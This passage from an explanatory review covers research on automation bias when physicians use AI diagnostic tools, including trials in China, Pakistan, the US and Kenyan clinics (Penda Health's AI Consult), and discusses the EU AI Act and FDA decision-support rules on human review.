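| Disagreement reminders | 71.7% | 0.040 | 76% |

On this reading, the reminder group was about as confident as the control group and had a better calibration score mainly because it was right more often. The better score would then add little evidence that reminders help physicians judge their own certainty.

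A physician can also score well on average while judging individual cases poorly. Someone who is 70% confident in each of ten diagnoses and gets seven right would have a perfect score on this measure without knowing which three are wrong. Physicians need to know which diagnoses are doubtful in order to resist bad advice.

The equal-responsibility group's score was significantly worse than the control group's (P < .001). If the implied figures are right, these physicians were the most confident group but were correct only half the time. Their overconfidence would be a clearer warning sign than their accuracy, which did not differ significantly from the control group's.

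### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less personally responsible when others share responsibility. A physician who thinks of the AI as partly answerable for a diagnosis might check its advice less carefully. Liu and Wu suggest that this may explain the equal-responsibility group's poor calibration, but acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible physicians felt.

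The trial's closest measure of responsibility was how much credit physicians gave themselves for the diagnoses. The equal-responsibility group took less credit than the control group, as diffusion of responsibility would predict, but so did the reminder group, which had the best accuracy. Sharing credit evidently need not make decisions worse. Credit may also be a poor measure of responsibility, since a physician can acknowledge the AI's help and still feel answerable for the result.

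The equal-responsibility message may also have led physicians to infer that the AI was good enough to deserve half the responsibility. That belief could raise confidence and encourage them to accept its advice without making them feel less responsible. Researchers could distinguish this from diffusion of responsibility by asking physicians how accurate they expect the AI to be and how responsible they feel.

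Telling physicians that they alone were responsible did not significantly change their accuracy or calibration. The control group may have held much the same belief without being told, because current arrangements, as Liu and Wu note, often place most of the liability on the individual clinician.

Liu and Wu also infer that liability pressure alone may not be enough to overcome bias. That goes further than their experiment allows, because they varied what physicians read about responsibility, not their actual liability. The patients were invented, so no participant could be sued over them. Real liability might make physicians more careful, or it might make them decide defensively, such as by following the AI because its advice would be easier to justify later.

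A hospital should also hesitate to tell physicians that they share responsibility equally with an AI, because the trial gives no sign that the message improves diagnoses and it could mislead physicians about their legal position.

### What EU and US rules ask of human review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

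Diagnostic AI will usually count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. But Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply to such devices, because an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that AI in medical devices now has until August 2028 to comply, a year later than originally planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI for the triage of emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027.

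Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since a general warning did not protect the medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues. A reminder like Liu and Wu's is more specific because it appears during a decision and prompts a check. Developers could use one to support the awareness that Article 14 requires, but the Article does not prescribe it, and they would still need to test whether it reduces over-reliance.

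In the US, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device. The law exempts software that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version from earlier that month, and the FDA still listed it as final in September.

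The fourth condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used and which patients it is for. It also recommends that the software point out relevant gaps in a patient's information, such as missing or unexpected values, and that developers put the most important information first to avoid overwhelming the user. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

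The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The previous guidance covered time pressure mainly under a different condition, on whether software supports or directs a clinician's judgement. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of that language and now considers time pressure and the level of automation when it assesses whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation.

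Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, even if it explains its output well, so mammography AI remains a medical device. A program that suggests diagnoses from a written case, as GPT-5.2 did in the Chinese trial, might qualify. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer a list of options rather than a specific diagnosis, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

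The fourth condition concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, not whether they do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that their software meets this condition, but it does not ask them to measure over-reliance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians sometimes gave up correct answers even though they could inspect the AI's sources. Physicians in Liu and Wu's trial also saw the AI's reasons, but at less than a minute per case they had little time to review them, even though none of the decisions was urgent.

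## Accuracy ratings and warning colours beside the AI's answer: two trials in Pakistan

Liu and Wu's reminders may have worked partly as a nudge, because they came with the AI's confidence level. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan have tested a nudge on its own. They first measured how much worse physicians' diagnoses were when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong. In a later trial they added an accuracy figure and a traffic light to the advice, and physicians who saw these scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The light was meant to mark doubtful answers, so the physicians may have thought harder about the advice or simply followed the light.

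### The cost of wrong advice to AI-trained physicians

In the first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional medical resources.

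The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to get ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
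|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was still right. If that group did as well as the other on the three unaltered cases, it averaged about 62% on the three altered ones, a loss of 23 points before any statistical adjustment. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

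The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may have come from lacking correct advice. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so even a physician who spotted every planted error might have scored lower than that group, having had to solve those three cases without ChatGPT's help.

An earlier trial by the same group suggests that the AI's help made a large difference. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), 58 physicians averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The two trials may have used different cases, so we can't compare their scores directly. Still, 62% on the altered cases may be no worse than these physicians would have scored without AI. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the loss came from following wrong advice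 and how much from lacking correct advice.

The first trial does establish that training is not a sufficient safeguard. The physicians had learned to evaluate a model's output critically, had more than 12 minutes per case and faced errors that the researchers had chosen to be detectable, yet they still did much worse when the advice was wrong. How much the training helped is unknown, because everyone in both trials received it.

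Trained physicians also failed to use good advice. In the earlier trial, the language model alone outscored the physicians using it by 11.5 points. A course that only made doctors more suspicious of AI could widen that gap.

### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the six-case format and randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work with or without a nudge meant to reduce automation bias. Both groups could open a panel with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

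According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registered plan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians could not chat with the model. The researchers generated the recommendations in advance so that everyone would see the same text. Because both groups got the same mixture of right and wrong advice, this trial avoids the first trial's problem with its comparison group.

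Physicians in the nudge group saw two additions when they opened the panel:

- At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which the researchers included to set realistic expectations before physicians read the recommendation.
- Below it, next to the recommendation, were a percentage rating and a red, orange or green light for that particular case.

To produce the rating, the researchers had three language models from different developers state their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, then took the average. The registered plan names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The colour depended on how the average compared with ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions:

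| Average confidence of the three models | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's test accuracy | Red |
| At or above its test accuracy, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose that ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90%. Confidence ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% average about 87%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average about 92%, so the light is orange, even though one of the three models gave a much lower rating. The light is green only if all three ratings are 100%. Unless the models often give ratings of 100%, most correct advice will get an orange light, and physicians will mainly have to tell orange from red. Even a green light came with a standard warning that the AI could be wrong.

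The general accuracy figure may have weakened the light's warning. Qazi and colleagues meant the figure to remind physicians that ChatGPT is fallible, but current models do well on medical tests. GPT-5.2, the next version, did well on China's licensing exam, for example. The advice in the trial was right only half the time, so a high accuracy figure would have encouraged physicians to trust that advice too much.

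The light seems more likely to have helped, because it distinguished between cases. However, every physician in the nudge group saw both additions, so the trial can't show what either would do alone.

### What a gain of 7.6 points means

The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = .016). The true benefit could therefore be slight or nearly twice the estimate.

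The meaning of a point depends on the marking scheme. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, physicians could earn 18 marks per case for the most accurate leading diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable one. They could also earn single marks for plausible alternatives, for findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and for next steps. The total appears to be 30 marks, which would make the leading diagnosis worth about 60% of the score. In the US trial by Everett and colleagues, the final diagnosis was worth only about a tenth.

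By that calculation, 7.6 points is a little over two marks per case. If the whole gain came from the leading diagnosis, it would equal correcting about one diagnosis in eight. That would be a substantial benefit for a display that requires no action and adds little reading. It would also be consistent with the experiment with a manipulative chatbot, where the only warning that clearly helped was one that users could dismiss.

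The headline figure combines cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. A hospital would need to see the two separately, because a nudge can produce the same average in different ways. The table shows three hypothetical combinations that each yield 7.6 points when half of the advice is wrong, and what each would yield if the AI were wrong one time in ten.

| Change in score when the advice is wrong | Change in score when the advice is right | Average change if half the advice is wrong | Average change if a tenth of the advice is wrong |
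|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| +10.2 | +5 | +7.6 | +5.5 |

In the middle row, the nudge makes physicians wary of all advice, so a clinic with a fairly accurate AI would be better off without the nudge. The bottom row is possible because a light can reassure as well as warn. A physician who doubts a correct recommendation may accept it after seeing a high rating, so a light could reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance, which a prompt that only makes people hesitate can't do. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours, which would help narrow down the possibilities.

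Their registration is more reassuring than the Chinese trial's because they submitted it on 26 December 2025, three weeks before the first physician enrolled. The final trial had 72 participants, although the registered target was still 50 when the researchers updated the entry in March 2026. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, and it would weaken the statistical result only if the researchers had decided to continue after looking at the scores.

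### Closer thinking or reliance on a second machine

A physician could have done well in this trial while still showing automation bias, by trusting the light instead of ChatGPT. If red appeared mainly on the planted errors, a physician who distrusted red advice and accepted the rest would have avoided most of the wrong diagnoses without reading ChatGPT's reasoning any more closely. The physician would still have needed to find the right diagnosis when the light was red.

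The benefit of a traffic light depends on how often it is wrong, which the average score does not show. A red light on correct advice could lead a physician to reject it. A green or orange light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, because it looks like confirmation from three other models. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous drug more often when the system flagged a safe one in its place than when it gave no alerts.

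The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. When researchers insert a mistake into a sound recommendation, it conflicts with what a capable model would recommend for the same case, so other models have a good chance of detecting it. In a clinic, the AI's own errors probably come disproportionately from difficult or misleading cases, where other models may make the same mistake.

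GPT-5.1 also supplied the advice and, according to the registered plan, a third of the rating. It could assess the planted errors as if someone else had made them, but assessing its own errors would mean judging conclusions it had already reached. Kenyan clinics use traffic-light alerts in live care, where no errors are planted.

Researchers could test whether physicians are thinking more closely or relying on the light by adding a group that sees the same display with the colours shuffled. Each physician in this group would see three red lights on randomly chosen cases, so the colours would attract attention without showing where the errors are. The researchers would drop the percentage ratings or shuffle them too, and explain the deception afterwards.

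The two explanations predict different behaviour when a red light appears beside correct advice. Physicians who respond to the light by checking the advice should usually find it correct and accept it, while those who follow the light would reject it. If the display makes physicians more careful in general, the shuffled group should also catch more errors than a group with no light. If physicians follow the colours, they should accept wrong advice more readily when the light is not red.

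With 36 physicians in the shuffled group, half of the 216 judgements would involve wrong advice, and half of those would come with a red light. That leaves about 54 judgements for each combination of advice and colour, which is enough to detect only a large difference. Researchers would need more physicians, or more cases per physician, to rule out a moderate one.

If the light improves diagnoses because it detects ChatGPT's errors, a hospital has a more direct option than showing physicians an error with a red light beside it. The software could withhold a recommendation that other models rate low for accuracy, or request a new one, before the physician sees anything. Lopez and colleagues did something similar when they kept only the next steps that appeared in most of 20 answers.

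A visible light makes more sense when the physician has information the models lack, such as how the patient looked or what an examination found. The physician can then use that information to settle a disagreement between the models. The trial could not test this advantage because ChatGPT and the physicians worked from the same written cases.

### Changing how the AI explains its answer

Another passive approach is to leave out the ratings and change how the AI presents its reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu.

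The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short reason for each (30), or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis (23). Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's own mistakes in place instead of planting errors, which makes the wrong advice more realistic than in the Lahore trials.

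In the table, a diagnosis counts as the AI's answer only if it was listed first. Most figures for how often radiologists followed the AI are ranges, because the rate depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
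| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only step-by-step reasoning improved significantly on having no AI. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists did follow far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the list, but about as many as with the single diagnosis. A designer who replaced a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning could expect radiologists to accept more correct advice, but there is no evidence here that the change would reduce over-reliance.

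Part of the improvement came from more accurate AI advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step than when they asked only for a diagnosis. Radiologists accepted correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Step-by-step reasoning kept a significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

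The radiologists also probably did not check the steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step explanation contained an error and 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct too. Careful checking should have made the faulty explanations less persuasive. Perhaps the radiologists recognised a correct diagnosis and paid little attention to the reasons, or found a detailed explanation convincing whatever it contained.

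Citations also seem to make advice more convincing whether or not it is right. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who judged that a cited source supported the AI's answer were less likely to resist wrong advice. They also adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that no source supported it. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so a persuasive answer may have influenced how physicians judged its sources.

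The skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues suggested that explanations may encourage more deference when they come before the physician's own judgement. Spitzer and colleagues did not vary the order, so their experiment can't show whether step-by-step reasoning would work better after radiologists had formed their own view.

The list's poor result is surprising, because listing alternatives is a standard defence against settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They cite research in which people tended not to notice missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the right one was second.

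The ranking may have misled the radiologists, who could have treated the first item as the AI's answer and given the rest little thought. The researchers also counted every matching diagnosis as following the AI, although some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and those at the top of its lists may have been more plausible. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a list can fail to protect against over-reliance than of how much it adds to the risk.

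Even so, US developers who offer a list of options to qualify for the FDA's exemption should test whether clinicians consider the alternatives or just take the first one. They could also try listing the options without a ranking, which Spitzer and colleagues did not test.

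## Alerts that must be read before continuing: AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool in a network of Kenyan clinics, uses colours to mark doubtful work by the clinician, whereas the traffic light in the Lahore trial marked doubtful advice from the AI. A language model checks the clinician's notes during the visit. If it detects what may be a serious mistake, the clinician must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

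In a 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors, but a randomised trial published in 2026 did not establish that their patients did better. Because the alerts warn clinicians about their own mistakes, they are better suited to reducing under-reliance on the AI than over-reliance. Reviewers of 1,000 red alerts from the trial found that clinicians had at least partly followed bad advice in 25 of 42 cases.

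### From a button to a background check

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who are not physicians, handle most visits. After three years of training and a one-year internship, they diagnose and prescribe independently.

In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians a first version of AI Consult that worked only on request. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback and read a response from an OpenAI model. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Use reached only about 60%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, so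 it was least likely to help when they were confident but mistaken.

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without being asked:

1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on from that field, the software sends everything recorded so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds instructions about Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practice.
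3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge.
4. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the record or leave it as it is. A change triggers another check.

A red alert is milder than a hard stop, because the clinician can dismiss it without changing anything or giving a reason.

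AI Consult is also a judgement-first design, because the clinician always writes first. But the model sees what the clinician has written, and Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to repeat clinicians' diagnoses. The model may therefore fail to flag a plausible mistake and show the clinician a green tick.

In the 2025 study, physicians who reviewed the records found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the AI's last rating of the treatment was green. That figure includes visits where the clinician could not see the rating, so it does not show that the green ticks misled anyone. But with errors this frequent, a green tick is weak evidence of correct treatment, and a clinician who trusts it could make an error of omission.

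### Timing and thresholds

Penda first considered checking the record when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and retracting it was awkward. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment when the clinician leaves a field.

If the AI checks the notes too early, it flags missing information that the clinician is about to add. An early fault made this worse by running another check whenever a clinician acknowledged a red alert, even if they were halfway through the next field. The unfinished notes could trigger a second red alert, and acknowledging that one could trigger a third. Engineers fixed the fault before the launch.

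The timing also depended on when clinicians wrote their notes. Some wrote them after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when an alert could no longer easily change the treatment. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a major change for some.

The threshold for a red alert mattered just as much, because clinicians might start to ignore the alerts if it was too low. Penda set the threshold by giving the model written definitions and examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Although these details were important, recording them all would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule.

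Penda added the other two signals after trying a version with only red pop-ups. The yellow bell marks less serious problems without interrupting clinicians. The green tick shows that the check has finished, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. In the 2025 study, the AI responded between seven and eight times per visit, so clinicians would have found it hard to tolerate having to acknowledge every response.

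### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. The AI also checked the notes of clinicians without the tool, without showing them alerts, so the researchers could count the alerts they would have received. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

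Seventeen of the 18 authors, including Korom, worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated the care. These physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, which limits how much the companies' interests could influence the ratings.

The researchers treated February as a period for clinicians to get used to the tool and based their main results on visits from March onwards. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult in each period, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the error rate may have been higher with the tool.

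| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool was associated with one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

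Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two reviewers rating the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict. Random disagreement like this makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the result.

A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asks about a symptom but doesn't record the answer looks careless to a reviewer, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more down. Fuller notes could explain part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, where the improvement was largest. They less convincingly explain the falls in wrong main diagnoses and wrong medicines.

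The improvement came with longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Visits with few AI responses took about the same time in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of responses grew, so clinicians probably spent the extra minutes dealing with the AI's feedback.

Penda also called patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not respond.

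### Acknowledging an alert is not the same as acting on it

Penda measured whether clinicians acted on the alerts by counting visits "left in red", where the AI's last response on some part of the record was still red. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so clinicians who received the pop-ups were fixing hardly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who never saw them.

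Part of the reason was technical. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear. In one case from the first month, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

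Penda sped up the software and began a campaign to make clinicians use the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

The reduction in diagnostic and treatment errors was also larger after these changes, although the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. We can't tell how much the coaching, the ranking and the faster software each contributed. We also can't tell what the forced acknowledgement added, because no group of clinicians had red alerts they could ignore. A clinic that copied the pop-up without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

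The ranking could encourage over-reliance, because a clinician who correctly overrules a red alert gets the same mark as one who ignores a good warning. In Penda's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians in that position can lower their left-in-red rate by following advice they disagree with.

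Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which the AI's advice had caused harm. But staff filed only 12 reports during the study, and they could report only mistakes that somebody had noticed.

### The 2026 randomised trial

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was more independent. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

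The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result changes direction because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The raw percentages are misleading if treatment fails more often at some clinics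 than at others.

The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious for a tool that had reduced diagnostic and treatment errors by about a seventh in the earlier study, especially since many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

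The clinicians' earlier experience with AI Consult may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study's rollout ended, and all of Penda's clinicians had been able to use the first version during 2024. Many in the control group had probably used the tool before the trial. If they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too.

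The reviewers' ratings of the records favoured the tool more clearly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI. The title of the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects these secondary results, not the main outcome.

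A better record may not mean the clinician made a better decision. The software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so reviewers may sometimes have been rating the AI's own words. The researchers found no clear improvement in specific treatments. Clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients in the AI group and 46% in the control group. Treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children did not differ significantly either, though the numbers for each condition were small.

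Patients in the AI group spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, after adjustment, which is some evidence that prescribing did change. Running the model cost four cents per patient. The researchers had not planned the spending comparison, and it doesn't show whether clinicians prescribed fewer antibiotics or cheaper ones.

### What clinicians did with bad advice

Most experiments on over-reliance use errors that researchers have planted or simulated. The Kenyan trial offers a rare look at how clinicians responded to an AI's own mistakes with real patients. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether that decision was justified. The paper's flow diagram shows how the first two judgements fit together:

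| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All red alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians at least partly followed bad advice in 25 of 42 cases (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 45% to 73%. They at least partly followed good advice 78% of the time.

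Clinicians could to some extent tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the bad advice outright, compared with 22% of the good advice. But they were about as likely to follow bad advice in full (21%) as good advice (20%). Of the 11 recommendations that the panel considered plainly unsafe and inappropriate, clinicians followed three in full and two in part.

The 60% is an upper estimate of over-reliance because a recommendation can contain both a sensible step and a harmful one, and a clinician who took only the sensible step still counts as partly following it. If we count only advice that clinicians followed in full, over-reliance falls to 21%. The right figure is probably in between.

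Under-reliance was much more common. Clinicians ignored good advice 206 times and followed only part of it 532 times. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had followed the advice in full in only 15 of those, in part in 487, and not at all in 214.

There were 22 good recommendations for every bad one. If all mistakes mattered equally, a prompt that made clinicians more sceptical of red alerts would have to cut over-reliance by 22 percentage points for every point it added to under-reliance. A prompt that raised acceptance of good advice would help these clinics more, if the panel was right about which advice was good.

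The panel considered only 18 of the 232 refusals justified, but some of the others may have been sound judgement rather than under-reliance. Panel members read the AI's advice before judging each decision, so they may have anchored on it. They also worked from the records, while the clinician had met the patient and might have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

The first version of the tool provides a rough comparison, because clinicians had to ask for its advice and no alert interrupted them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians adopted 58% of these, 25 fully and 42 partly. The figure for red alerts was almost the same, at 60%, so there is no sign that having to acknowledge alerts made clinicians better at resisting bad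 advice. However, the two reviews used different panels and definitions, and the comparison could easily miss a modest change in either direction.

The safety review also reports that clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice, and concludes that they were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The comparison is uneven because the review counted harmful advice as adopted if any of it appeared in the final notes, but beneficial advice only if it reduced a danger that reviewers had found in the clinician's first notes.

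Some of the harmful advice also came from the clinician. When the researchers looked again at the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. In such cases, the clinician appeared to have adopted bad advice, although the AI had only failed to object. A check that sees the clinician's plan first is prone to this failure.

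### Fewer red alerts: learning or writing for the AI?

Clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts as the 2025 study went on. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response on any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. For clinicians without the tool, whose notes the AI checked silently, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. The same model rated both groups, so a change in the threshold doesn't explain the fall.

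Help from earlier alerts in the same visit doesn't fully explain the decline either. An alert about the patient's history could lead to a better diagnosis before the AI checked the diagnosis, but Korom and colleagues found the same decline when they looked only at the history checks, which come first. They conclude that AI Consult was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes.

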